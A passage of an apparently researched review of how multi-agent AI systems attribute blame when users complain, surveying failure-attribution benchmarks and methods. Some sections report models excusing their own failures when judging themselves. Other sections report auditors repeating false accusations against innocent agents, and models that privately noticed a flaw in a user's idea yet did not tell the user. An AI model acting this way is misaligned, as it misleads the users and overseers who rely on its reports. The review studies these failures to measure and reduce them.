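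The researchers used deliberately damaged answers to test how useful such comments are when they contain less detail. In one kind of damage, a model removed an essential detail, so that a command meant to delete inactive accounts would delete every account. The most detailed comment explained how to fix the answer, a vaguer one described only the problem, and the vaguest said only that the answer was wrong. The researchers tried the two vaguer kinds on 400 damaged answers for each of two models.

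| What the user's comment contained | Errors fixed by the larger model | Errors fixed by the smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "that's wrong" helped, though much less than a correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* overstates the result a little in its title, since the larger model fixed most of the errors without any comment. The comments were also better than a customer's would be, because the model that damaged each answer also wrote the comment on it, with exact information about the error. Nearly every complaint was justified. A user who objects to a correct answer could push a model in the wrong direction, but this test did not measure that effect.

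A model used to check whether a complaint led to a better answer can also miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected damaged answers that a model had repaired with the user's comment but not without it, then asked an LLM judge to compare the two versions. The judge chose the repaired version in 80.9 percent of the smaller model's cases but only 54.6 percent of the larger model's. It sometimes chose an answer that still contained the error, and further analysis suggested that it favored changes in style over corrections to content.

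Models also had more trouble judging errors they could not fix themselves. When the larger model acted as judge, it picked the smaller model's repaired answer 87.7 percent of the time if the larger model could repair the same error without a comment, and 72.2 percent of the time if it needed one. A model is thus more likely to miss the value of the complaints that add most to its knowledge. If a developer asks the same model to route a complaint and approve the resulting change, the model could reject a correct repair.

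### Separating the parts of a complaint

One message can contain several requests with different consequences. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, present SLIFT, a method that uses a language model to split a message into its smallest self-contained parts and compares each part with the original task. Let V(x) be the set of all answers that fully satisfy the task x, and V(x; c) the answers in that set that also have the property c requested by one part of the message. The part then gets one of three labels:

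- *Fix*, if V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer must have the property, so the request corrects an error.
- *Spec*, if V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. Some valid answers have the property and others don't, so the request refines an answer that could already be acceptable.
- *Null*, if the part gives no reliable direction for improving the answer, for instance because it is ambiguous or asks for something unrelated.

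Suppose the refund customer had written: "The assistant lied. The limit is 14 days. Please use bullet points next time, and where is my loyalty card?" The 14-day limit is a Fix, because an answer that gives 30 days is wrong. Bullet points are a Spec, and the loyalty card is a Null because it belongs to a different request. "The assistant lied" doesn't describe any property of a refund answer, so it would probably be a Null too. If the model interpreted it as a demand for a true answer, it would be a Fix, but it would add nothing to the sentence about 14 days.

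SLIFT trains two small sets of additional weights on top of one unchanged model, and the labels determine what each set learns. Fixes train one set to change the model's default behavior. Specs train the other to read a finished answer and decide whether it needs further refinement. Nulls lead to no positive update. This separation keeps one customer's preference for bullet points from becoming the default for every answer.

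SLIFT has no label for the cause of an error, and it doesn't need one when there is only one model to correct. But the refund system has to route a Fix like "give the current limit" to an agent. The Fix could mean that the retriever should find the current page or that the writer should read it properly, and the wording doesn't make clear which.

The labels also do not show that a user's correction is true. The model assigns them from the task and the separated part of the message, without searching for further evidence. If the customer had insisted on a 60-day limit, a model without access to the shop's policy could label that a Fix too. The developer would need to check the claim against the policy before changing any agent.

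### What a router can use

The refund complaint gives a router good reason to suspect that something went wrong, though customers are sometimes mistaken. Any correction in it also shows what the customer wanted or expected, which the router can compare with the trace. The complaint does not establish the cause, even when the customer names one with confidence. But someone who has seen the inner workings, such as an employee who opened the document store and found the expired page, is offering evidence of the cause that a developer can check.

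A complaint that blames the wrong agent can still be useful if the router treats it as a report of where the error became visible. The customer read the false deadline in the writer's reply, so the error must have arisen in that reply or earlier. In the three-agent refund system, this rules out no one, because the writer acts last. If another agent had sent her a satisfaction survey afterward, the router could rule out that agent.

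## How often language models name the right agent

The refund customer's complaint doesn't rule out any of the three agents, so the router has to use the trace to find the one at fault. Researchers have tested language models on this task since 2025, mostly by giving a model the log of a failed run and comparing its answer with the known answer. They report agent accuracy, the share of failures for which the model names the right agent, and step accuracy, the share for which it names the exact step where the decisive error occurred.

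### The 2025 starting point

Later work follows the pattern of Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset of 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts settled the labels by discussion, and each label identifies one agent and one step. In 126 of the logs, which average 8.7 steps, software had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58, which average 51.6 steps, come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which one agent directs a fixed set of specialists.

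Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a model to find the decisive error. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names the agent and the step. In the second, it reads from the beginning and decides after each step whether the decisive error has happened. In the third, a binary search, it judges which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains.

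Reading everything at once was the best way to identify the right agent, with 53.5 percent accuracy. Going step by step worked best for identifying the right step, but accuracy was only 14.2 percent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. A developer who routed complaints using the first method would have changed the wrong agent almost half the time.

### Scores in late 2026

Researchers still use the same logs, so they can separate the effect of better models from that of better methods. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) reran the simplest method, in which the model reads the whole log at once, and showed the model the correct answer to the original task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 named the right agent in 65.8 percent of the logs and the right step in 28.3 percent.

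Their own method changes what the model reads. It works backward from the final result, linking steps where one agent handed work to another or where the same unusual number or name recurs. The model then gets those steps in detail and the rest of the run in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, this raised agent accuracy to 69.6 percent and step accuracy to 46.2 percent. An older method called A2P, which guides the model's reasoning within a single prompt, reached 66.3 and 43.5 percent with the same model. The new method therefore identified the right agent in six more logs and the right step in five more.

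Some of the improvement in step accuracy may come from the answer format rather than better judgment. On the 58 long logs, three models that read each log all at once each found the right step in two. When another research team gave a model the same steps as numbered choices, it found the right one in 14. The first three models may have identified the right step more often than they could give its number.

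In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) withheld the correct answer, which is closer to the position of a router whose customer has written only that the assistant lied. They report average accuracies of 66.8 percent for naming the right agent and 57.6 percent for the right step over five sets of failures, three of which contain errors planted by researchers. On the 184 Who&When logs alone, their results work out at 64.1 percent for agents and 46.7 percent for steps.

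A small trained model can also help a large one. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a model with fewer than 10 million parameters on 3,208 labelled failures from a collection built for *AgenTracer*. On other failures from that collection, it named the right agent in 81.0 percent of cases and the right step in 63.3 percent. On Who&When, without further training, those figures were only 45.7 and 20.1 percent, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better from the logs alone. But when DeepSeek also received the small model's output, it did better than either model alone.

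| Method, tested on all 184 Who&When logs | Reported by | Correct answer shown | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Jiang and colleagues | No | 58.7% | 22.3% |
| The same, with the small model's predictions | Jiang and colleagues | No | 67.4% | 43.5% |
| BLADE | Guo and colleagues | No | 64.1% | 46.7% |
| Everything at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Luo and colleagues | Yes | 65.8% | 28.3% |
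| A2P, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Luo and colleagues | Yes | 66.3% | 43.5% |
| CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Luo and colleagues | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |

Step accuracy has roughly tripled since 2025, while agent accuracy has risen by about 16 points. The best method in the table still names the wrong agent in three out of ten failures.

### Checking how each agent used its information

Guo and colleagues describe a failure that shows why tracing an answer to its source isn't enough. A team of agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. Tracing that answer leads back to the program, which was right.

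BLADE examines the handoffs between agents. It uses Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text.

1. For each event in the log, Jev picks the earlier event that it most likely depends on. Separate questions cover events that repeat, contradict or repair an earlier one. BLADE keeps every link with a probability of at least 0.3.
2. For each event, BLADE selects up to two likely sources, and Jev judges how the later agent used them. It has nine labels to choose from. Some mean that the agent used the source faithfully, others that it passed on or repaired an existing error, and others that it introduced a new one, for instance by misreading the source. The agent that wrote "Quincy" should get a label of the last kind, and any agent that merely repeated it should not.
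3. Jev reads the whole log again with these findings attached and chooses the decisive step. Whoever took that step gets the blame. Jev can still choose a step that raised no suspicion in the second stage.

In the refund case, the second stage should clear the writer, which used its page faithfully. It might clear the retriever too, because the trace doesn't show that the page had expired.

The links alone helped only a little and sometimes hurt. Adding the judgments about how agents used their sources raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets where the researchers tested this. On the 58 long Who&When logs, the gain was two more correct answers, and a plain binary search did equally well. The evidence for the method is stronger across all five sets, where it beat reading everything at once by an average of 5.6 points (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 8.6).

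### Asking what went wrong before asking who did it

Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *VerifyMAS* that a model that inspects agents one at a time focuses too much on small local errors and misses failures that appear only in the interactions between agents.

The method starts with a fixed list of error types and turns each into a statement that doesn't name a specific agent, such as that some agent departed from the task's requirements. A language model reads the full log and decides whether it supports the statement, contradicts it, or is inconclusive. If the log supports the statement, the model then names the agent or agents responsible.

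This method suits Case A, in which the retriever returned both policies and the writer copied the expired one. The log would support the statement that an agent overlooked important information, and the second question would then lead to the writer. In the original refund story, nothing in the log suggests that the page was out of date, so the model should leave the matter open, and a router could reasonably abstain.

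Qiao and colleagues report F1 scores, which drop both when a model blames agents that made no error and when it misses ones that did, so their numbers aren't comparable with the accuracies above. On a benchmark called Aegis-Bench, the method raised GPT-4.1's score for naming agents from 37.5 to 49.5. On Who&When, GPT-4.1's score rose only from 42.3 to 42.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 55.6 to 43.3. Yet all eight models that the researchers tested on Who&When got better at recognizing the type of error. Recognizing the error evidently wasn't enough for these models, which are now fairly old, to name the agent responsible.

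### Planted errors are easier to find

Human labels are slow to produce and open to dispute. *Who&When Pro* avoids both problems by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error, so the agent at fault is known in advance. This method produced 12,326 failures.

Models do much better on planted failures than on natural ones. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on Magentic-One runs, using natural failures from Who&When and planted ones from a newer collection. BLADE identified the right agent in 58.6 percent of the natural failures and 84.0 percent of the planted ones. It identified the right step in 31.0 percent and 80.9 percent, respectively. The length of the runs explains part of the gap. Among the planted failures, BLADE's step accuracy was 78.8 percent when the agents took four to seven steps and 56.1 percent when they took more.

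Planted errors can also leave traces that real mistakes would not. Before testing, Guo and colleagues had to remove a record of instructions that would have revealed the planted step in 636 of 811 runs. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to rank steps by the words and letter sequences they contain. It found 90.9 percent of the planted errors, and 86.8 percent when the task was removed and the content words were hidden. Because it did almost as well without the content, the program was probably responding more to the form of the steps than to faulty reasoning.

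The model that Duan and colleagues tested was less successful on unfamiliar systems. On agent frameworks it had not seen in training, it found 49.0 percent of the planted errors, slightly less than the 49.4 percent that always picking the last step would have found. On natural failures from another benchmark, it found 27.1 percent, even after training on similar ones. A developer choosing a router should give far more weight to results on natural failures than to results on planted errors.

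The hardest of these tests use long natural runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 hand-labelled failures from runs averaging 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 steps followed the decisive error before the run ended. The researchers' own method named the right role in 51.1 percent of the failures and the exact step in 24.1 percent. Luo and colleagues, who withheld the correct answer on this benchmark, obtained 52.3 and 23.6 percent with their method and a different model. The best of the older methods they reran reached 54.2 percent for roles, so even it missed the right role in nearly half the failures.

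### What the full trace adds

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. In the refund case, such a log would show the writer's promise of 30 days but not the page it was working from, so a reader couldn't tell whether the writer had copied the deadline or made it up. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that, from the outputs alone, developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21 percent of the Who&When cases. Some of the errors models make on those logs may therefore be unavoidable.

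The same researchers built a benchmark, TraceElephant, that includes the missing information. It has 220 failures from two multi-agent systems and a coding assistant whose modules count as agents. Each trace includes every agent's input and a description of the system and its settings. To measure how much this information helps, the researchers gave a model the correct answer and tools for looking through the trace, then removed parts of the record.

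| What the model could see | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The 76 percent improvement in step accuracy that the paper reports between the first and last rows is relative, and amounts to 13 percentage points. Agent accuracy improves by 12 points, which is more than Luo and colleagues gained on Who&When by replacing the simplest approach with their own. A developer can get this improvement by keeping better records.

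Letting the model also rerun the system from a suspicious step added less, raising step accuracy to 33.3 percent and agent accuracy to only 66.7 percent. The researchers suggest that a full trace already shows most of what matters about the agents' roles. The replays also tested only one step at a time, so they could miss joint faults like case B.

### Why the exact step is harder to find

A model that names the right step has also found the right agent, but the reverse doesn't hold. If the retriever searches ten times and only the seventh search goes wrong, a model that picks any of the other nine still gets credit for the agent. The gap between agent and step scores should disappear when each agent acts only once. Guo and colleagues included runs from MetaGPT, which passes work along a line of agents, and on those runs BLADE scored 65.4 percent for both agent and step.

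People also find the step harder to identify than the agent. TraceElephant's annotators, working separately, agreed more closely on the agent than on the step (0.72 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Early mistakes are especially hard to locate because their effects may take a long time to show. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8 percent for errors in the first third of the run and 52 percent for those in the last third.

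Many wrong answers are far from the right step. On the long runs of LongRCA, the method by Luo and colleagues found the exact step in 23.6 percent of cases and came within five steps in 36.2 percent. A developer who plans to edit an agent's standing instructions may only need to know which agent made the mistake, but training on individual messages also requires knowing the step.

### What guessing would score

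An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents the model had to choose from. A random pick among the planner, retriever and writer would be right a third of the time. *Who&When Pro* reports that, in its text runs, random guessing named the right agent in 41.0 percent of cases on average, and always blaming the agent that acted first was right in 57.0 percent. Qwen2.5-14B, a small older model, scored 58.5 percent after reading the logs, only 1.5 percentage points more than always blaming the first agent.

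Models have more room to improve on simple guesses when finding the faulty step than when naming the agent. On the 126 short Who&When logs, a random guess found the right step in 11.9 percent of cases and always picking the first step found it in 15.9 percent, compared with 54.0 percent for BLADE. In TraceElephant, random guessing was right 8.7 percent of the time. In some test sets, however, a step's position alone is a strong clue to whether it is faulty, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports for failures in customer-service tasks. Developers of a router should compare its accuracy with similar simple baselines, because a router that scores 60 percent may have learned only that the planner is usually to blame.

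### Failure tests without a complaint

The models scored so far received a log, usually the task, and sometimes the correct answer, but never a real person's complaint. No published benchmark appears to test whether a model can match real users' complaints to the right one of several agents. The closest work is *TRACE*, which simulated complaints about a single assistant, *SIRCA*, which starts from a negative comment but labels the steps of a run, and *FaulT-Bench*, whose tickets concern computer networks.

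Tests that showed or withheld the correct answer give a rough estimate of how much a customer's correction helps the router. A customer who writes "the limit is 14 days" gives the router the answer, and one who writes only "the assistant lied" does not. In TraceElephant, withholding the answer lowered agent accuracy from 65.9 to 59.1 percent and step accuracy from 30.3 to 26.1 percent. A correction may therefore raise agent accuracy by about seven points when the router has a full trace, provided the correction is true, as the answers in the test were.

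The benchmarks also leave out complaints about runs in which nothing went wrong. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses Who&When, TraceElephant and a third collection, in which every run failed and every label names one step and one agent. Such a test doesn't penalize a model for always blaming an agent. *CatchBench* (2026) partly addresses this by also testing whether a system can predict failure during a run without raising too many false alarms, but it doesn't test whether the system can recognize when a customer's complaint is mistaken, which a router also has to do.

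A model usually cannot blame anything outside the list of agents. BLADE must pick an event from the log, so it could never name the neglected document store. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a test on software engineering tasks that also lets the model answer that the task itself was defective. GPT-5.2 Codex, which could run code and tests, agreed with human judgments almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.833 against 0.929, where 1 is perfect). Weaker models too often blamed the task instead of the agent. Software is a favorable case because a test can show whether the code works, while a refund conversation has no equivalent.

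Most of the benchmarks, unlike MP-Bench, also accept only one agent as the right answer. Real routers may therefore do somewhat better than these scores suggest in situations like case A, where either of two repairs would work. But they may do worse when an accusation is misleading, like the refund customer's, because the benchmarks contain none of these.

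## Which agent gets blamed by mistake

A router's accuracy doesn't show whether its mistakes are spread across several agents or fall on one. Suppose two routers each handle 100 complaints about faults in the refund system's retriever, and each sends 60 of them to the retriever. The first splits the remaining 40 evenly between the planner and the writer, while the second sends all 40 to the writer. Both are right 60 percent of the time, but the second gives the writer twice as many undeserved corrections. A routing matrix would show this difference, because it gives the share of critiques sent to each agent for faults caused by each agent.

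In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier that read one turn of a run at a time. Each found the faulty turn in 82 of 163 failures, but only 36 of those failures were the same. The classifier did better on planted errors and GPT-4.1 did better on natural ones. On Aegis, a benchmark where several agents can share the fault, a rule that blamed every agent had an F1 score of 49.2, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0. But the rule named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5 percent of cases, compared with 20.7 percent for GPT-4.1.

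Several experiments suggest that many errors are systematic, although the agent that gets the undeserved blame differs from one system to another.

### An auditor that repeats the agents' suspicions

In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain in which six agents certify raw materials, manufacture a product, inspect it, ship it, and receive it at a warehouse and then a shop. Each agent completes its step and reports whether it noticed a problem, what kind, and which step it suspects as the origin, with an explanation. The agents can't read one another's reports.

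Arslan planted a defect at one of the first five steps, equally often at each. Some defects were inconsistencies, such as a quantity that contradicted earlier figures, and others were omissions, such as a missing inspection record. A different model, the auditor, then had to name the step where the defect entered. Random guessing among the five steps would be right 20 percent of the time.

When GPT-4.1 Mini ran the six agents, the auditor named the true origin in 26.0 percent of cases from the agents' reports and in 63.9 percent from the raw documents. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran them, the auditor was about equally accurate with the reports (63.2 percent) and the documents (63.3 percent). On both sets of chains, the auditor chose a step that some agent had already suggested in 95 percent of cases, so its accuracy depended heavily on the quality of those suggestions.

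In 59.5 percent of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases, no agent had suggested the true origin. In those cases, the auditor was right 4.1 percent of the time when working from the reports, compared with 60.3 percent when working from the documents. Always naming the fifth step would have scored 31.0 percent. Confusion alone would have left accuracy near chance, so the auditor was evidently following the agents' wrong suggestions.

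When a record was missing, GPT-4.1 Mini blamed the first step 95 percent of the time, and the kind of record made little difference. The first step always belonged to the company that certified raw materials, so the experiment can't fully distinguish between a tendency to blame whoever comes first and a tendency to blame that company. Agents could have left the suspected origin blank, but they did so in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the reports that raised a problem.

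How often agents correctly identified a defect's origin depended on where the defect entered. Even when one company ran all six steps, the accuracy of agents one step after the defect ranged from 5.4 to 97.7 percent. Arslan therefore rejected the explanation that agents were protecting their own companies. They had seemed to be doing so because, when a different company ran each step, GPT-4.1 Mini's agents identified the origin in 6.1 percent of cases where their own company had caused the defect and 37.2 percent where another had.

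The auditor also relayed false alarms. Arslan gave it runs without any defect and told it there might or might not be one. In 7,996 runs where every agent had stayed silent, the auditor accused no one. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor accused an innocent party in 34.4 percent of the GPT-4.1 Mini runs and 62.6 percent of the Claude runs.

An earlier version of the auditor's instructions said that a defect had been introduced, and the auditor agreed there was one in 62.3 and 83.3 percent of the silent, defect-free runs. Arslan treats these figures as a sign that the auditor was following its instructions and draws no conclusion from them about fabricated accusations. But a feedback router is usually in a similar position, because it receives a complaint that something went wrong.

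### Deleting one line from the reports

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show that the agents' suspicions caused the errors. Arslan therefore edited each report, deleting only the clause that named the suspected origin. In the results below, a suggestion is "wrong" if no agent in the chain had named the true origin.

| Chain model | Agents' suggestion | Auditor's accuracy with the clause | Accuracy without it | Change in points |
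|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

Deleting the clause helps when the agents are wrong and hurts when they are right. Whether it pays overall depends on how often they are wrong. If w is the share of cases with a wrong suggestion, the average change in accuracy for the GPT-4.1 Mini chains is

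41.2w − 14.7(1 − w) = 55.9w − 14.7.

This is positive when w is greater than 14.7/55.9, or about 26 percent. The same calculation for the Claude chains gives about 25 percent.

The agents' suggestions were wrong in 59.5 percent of the GPT-4.1 Mini cases and about 27 percent of the Claude cases, so the formula predicts gains of 18.6 and 0.7 points. Arslan reports that overall accuracy rose from 26.0 to 35.5 percent on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and from 63.2 to 63.5 percent on the Claude chains. The Claude gain is close to the prediction, but the GPT-4.1 Mini gain is only about half the predicted size, probably because the overall figures cover a somewhat different set of cases.

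The 26 percent threshold would not apply to every router. Arslan repeated the test with two stronger auditors. When the suggestions from GPT-4.1 Mini chains were wrong, deleting the clause raised GPT-5's accuracy from 5.0 to 28.1 percent and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13.5 to 52.5 percent. The stronger models were clearly still following bad suggestions. But deleting correct suggestions lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.5 to 30.0 points, and for GPT-5 on these chains, deletion would improve overall accuracy only if well over 40 percent of the suggestions were wrong.

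In a second simulated setting, six software vendors took a program from source code to release. Deleting wrong suggestions raised accuracy by 47.7 points on the GPT-4.1 Mini chains and 61.1 points on the Claude chains, and deleting correct ones did not clearly lower it. The rest of the record contained enough evidence to find the origin without the agents' opinions.

A developer could apply this to the refund system by storing each agent's observations separately from its conclusions. If the writer reports that the planner probably caused the problem, the router could read the writer's observations first and see the accusation only if such accusations have usually been right in past cases. Arslan recommends a similar separation.

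Arslan had set out to test a different idea, that agents would report fewer defects when told that responsibility was shared, and that this effect would grow as more companies took part. The experiment compared chains run by one, three and six companies, using 345,600 requests for each chain model. Arslan found no such growth, with estimates of +1.1 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and −1.3 for Claude, and both confidence intervals included zero.

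Telling agents that responsibility was shared made them somewhat worse at distinguishing defective runs from clean ones, by 3.8 and 5.9 points, regardless of how many companies took part. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the effect depended on one especially emphatic wording. Arslan hadn't registered that comparison or the one-clause test in advance, but the later tests with stronger auditors and software vendors followed plans fixed before the data came in. Both settings were simulations, and neither included customer complaints.

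### Agents that judge themselves

A developer might save money by having one of the agents act as the router, but that agent would then sometimes have to judge its own work. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models, like people, excuse their own failures more readily than those of others.

GPT-5.1 wrote descriptions of 200 failures, each with two plausible causes. In some, a program times out, which may have happened because the server was slow or because a setting was poorly chosen. Half of the failures involved a person and an agent, and half involved a planning agent and an agent that carried out the plan. Each model judged every failure twice, once as the agent that had failed and once as an outside reviewer. Each time, it had to decide whether the cause was internal to the agent or external, such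 as a vague request.

| Model | Person and agent: blamed the agent only as reviewer | Person and agent: blamed the agent in both roles | Two agents: blamed the agent only as reviewer | Two agents: blamed the agent in both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5 | 94 | 23 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 72 | 23 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 17 | 79 | 23 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 83 | 31 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 18 | 74 | 25 | 28 |
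| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 51 | 29 | 32 |

Models' answers changed between roles mostly in one direction, so inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain the changes. In 23 of 100 failures between two agents, GPT-5.1 excused itself when it was the agent but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer. It did the reverse in only 3.

GPT-5.1 blamed the agent rather than the user in both roles in 94 of the 100 cases involving a person, and it never blamed an external cause in both roles. This suggests that it blames the agent by default, because it had written the failures so that the user could plausibly be responsible. If the refund customer had asked about the wrong order, a router with the same default would still choose an agent to correct. The 94 percent is not an error rate, because the failures have no correct answer. The forced choice may also exaggerate the problem, since a real router could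 be allowed to abstain.

Li and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to overcome the effect of its role. The resulting model, ReTAS, states the reaction that its role suggests, then argues the opposite, and finally reaches a conclusion from the evidence. They first trained it on examples of this pattern written by GPT-5.1, then rewarded it for using the right format and for correctly diagnosing the fault and answering the original question.

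The training tasks resemble the choice between blaming the refund retriever and blaming the writer. One stage retrieves evidence and the next uses it to answer a question. The first stage is at fault if necessary evidence is missing, and the second is at fault if the evidence is sufficient but the answer is wrong. A third label covers correct answers.

On questions about financial reports, ReTAS diagnosed 71.2 percent of cases correctly, up from 51.2 percent before training. It excused itself in one role and blamed the agent in the other in 5.4 percent of cases, compared with 22.7 percent when the researchers prompted the untrained model to take both roles. On database questions, accuracy rose from 33.0 to 61.4 percent, and the same inconsistency occurred in 10.2 percent of cases, compared with 22.2 percent for the prompted model.

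The database result is less impressive than it looks because 672 of the 1,034 test cases contain no fault, so a model that always answered "correct" would apparently score 65.0 percent. The reduction in role bias is more encouraging, and some of it carried over to unfamiliar material. In ambiguous failures between two agents, the model trained on financial questions excused itself when it was the agent but blamed the agent when it was the reviewer in 11 of 100 cases, compared with 29 for the untrained model.

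Models may be less self-serving than people when they share a decision. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared 764 people with 800 Llama-3.3-70B agents in a foraging game with a predator. Moving closer to the predator brought a larger reward but a greater risk of attack. Two players each chose a location, the pair went to the midpoint, and both then divided the credit for a harvest or the blame for an attack.

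On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more credit for successes than blame for failures, compared with 0.031 for the agents. People also took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner, and this effect was stronger after an attack than after a harvest. Among the agents, the effect was stronger after a harvest, so their division of blame followed the players' actual choices less closely than their division of credit did. That would be a weakness in a router, which deals mostly with failures. The researchers tested only one model, to which they had assigned different attitudes to risk.

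### Letting the agents vote

Agents tend to excuse themselves, but Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) found in *POIROT* that asking them to identify what caused a failure can work well if they judge independently. A model first lists every component that could have failed, including equipment, data feeds and people. Each agent then privately reviews its own work and that of the others, and votes for one or more components, or for none. The components with the most votes get the blame.

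The researchers compared this procedure with a single model that read the whole log, using three models and three sets of failures: 121 logs from Who&When, failures in a simulated clinic where children learn to walk with a robot's help, and failures in a simulated trading firm with twelve agents. Independent votes were more accurate in all nine combinations of model and failure set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. On Who&When, the gains ranged from 7 to 25 percentage points.

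The comparison is somewhat biased toward the votes. The tally always named as many components as were actually faulty, while the single evaluator had to decide how many to name, and any extra name made its answer wrong. Voting also used 5 to 23 times as many tokens in the two simulations. Still, the gains in the trading firm were large, and they depended on keeping the agents apart.

| Model | Single evaluator | Independent votes | Votes after reading one another's reviews | Votes after also questioning one another |
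|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 36.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 34.3% | 48.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 53.9% | 50.0% |

A harmless oddity in the trading data explains much of this pattern. A data feed supplied company results from after the simulated date, and most of the agents' reviews mentioned it. An agent voting alone usually named the component with the planted fault. But after reading that other agents suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, which works with those results, it often added that analyst to its vote. So many agents did this that the analyst received at least as many votes as the faulty component.

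The Bull Researcher agent initially reported no anomalies. After reading the other reviews, it blamed both the real culprit and an innocent analyst. Arslan's auditor made a similar mistake when it followed the suspicions in the agents' reports. Both experiments suggest that developers who want several opinions should collect them before any agent sees the others' conclusions.

The single evaluator also tended to blame particular agents. In 85 trading trials for each model, a component other than the Fundamentals Analyst was at fault, yet the evaluator named that analyst in 42, 68 and 36 of them. In the clinic, it made almost the opposite error, nearly always missing faults by the diagnosing doctor, who acts first. In the 180 trials that involved such a fault, it found the exact set of faulty components in only 3, and it usually blamed an agent downstream or reported no fault. In Arslan's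 supply chain, GPT-4.1 Mini instead blamed the first step too often, so a developer can't correct for position without first measuring which way a particular router errs.

Abstaining helped here. After reviewing their own work, the GPT-OSS 20B agents in the trading firm cast empty votes 55 percent of the time, and nearly three-quarters of their remaining votes included the culprit. Arslan's agents could have abstained too but rarely did. The clinic also provides some evidence that agents are reluctant to blame people. In one planted fault, the child's parent pressed for too many therapy sessions, and in the full version of the procedure, agents based on the two GPT-OSS models almost never blamed the parent.

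### When the complaint contains a wrong diagnosis

The refund customer accused the assistant in general, but a more technical user might write, "I think the planner asked for the wrong policy." In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to this kind of confident mistake by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks. For programming tasks, a model with access to the correct fix wrote a suggestion that pointed to the wrong file, change or cause. The tasks could still be solved, and the agents could run code to check the user's suggestion.

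| Model | Software bugs fixed, without suggestion | With wrong suggestion | Terminal tasks completed, without suggestion | With wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.2% | 68.8% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.0% | 70.8% | 68.5% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.8% | 71.4% | 67.4% | 53.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90.0% | 75.5% | 67.9% | 61.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 80.5% | 64.0% | 76.5% | 58.0% |

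The largest loss was on terminal tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 46.7 percent of its original score. Wu and colleagues also separately examined the software bugs that each model had fixed without a suggestion. When given the wrong suggestion, the models failed to fix 13.1 to 28.6 percent of these bugs. They might have failed to fix some of them on a second attempt anyway, so the suggestions probably didn't cause every failure.

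These losses are much larger than those from the misleading trouble tickets in *FaulT-Bench*, although agents could check the facts in both tests. One likely reason is that the programming suggestions came from a model that had the right answer and could produce a tempting alternative. Customers' wrong guesses would rarely mislead a router as effectively.

A general warning about bad advice reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on terminal tasks from 46.7 to 18.3 percent of its original score but made no real difference on software bugs. Telling the model exactly which suggestion to ignore removed most of the loss, but to do that a developer would need to know in advance that the customer was wrong.

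In simulated customer-service conversations, Wu and colleagues found that the models noted a flaw in the user's idea in their private reasoning in 92.1 percent of runs on average. The three Gemini models failed to tell the user in 23.0 to 33.8 percent of the runs where they had noticed it. A router could likewise recognize that the planner was not at fault and still send it the complaint, although the study measured completed tasks and conversations, not the routing of blame.

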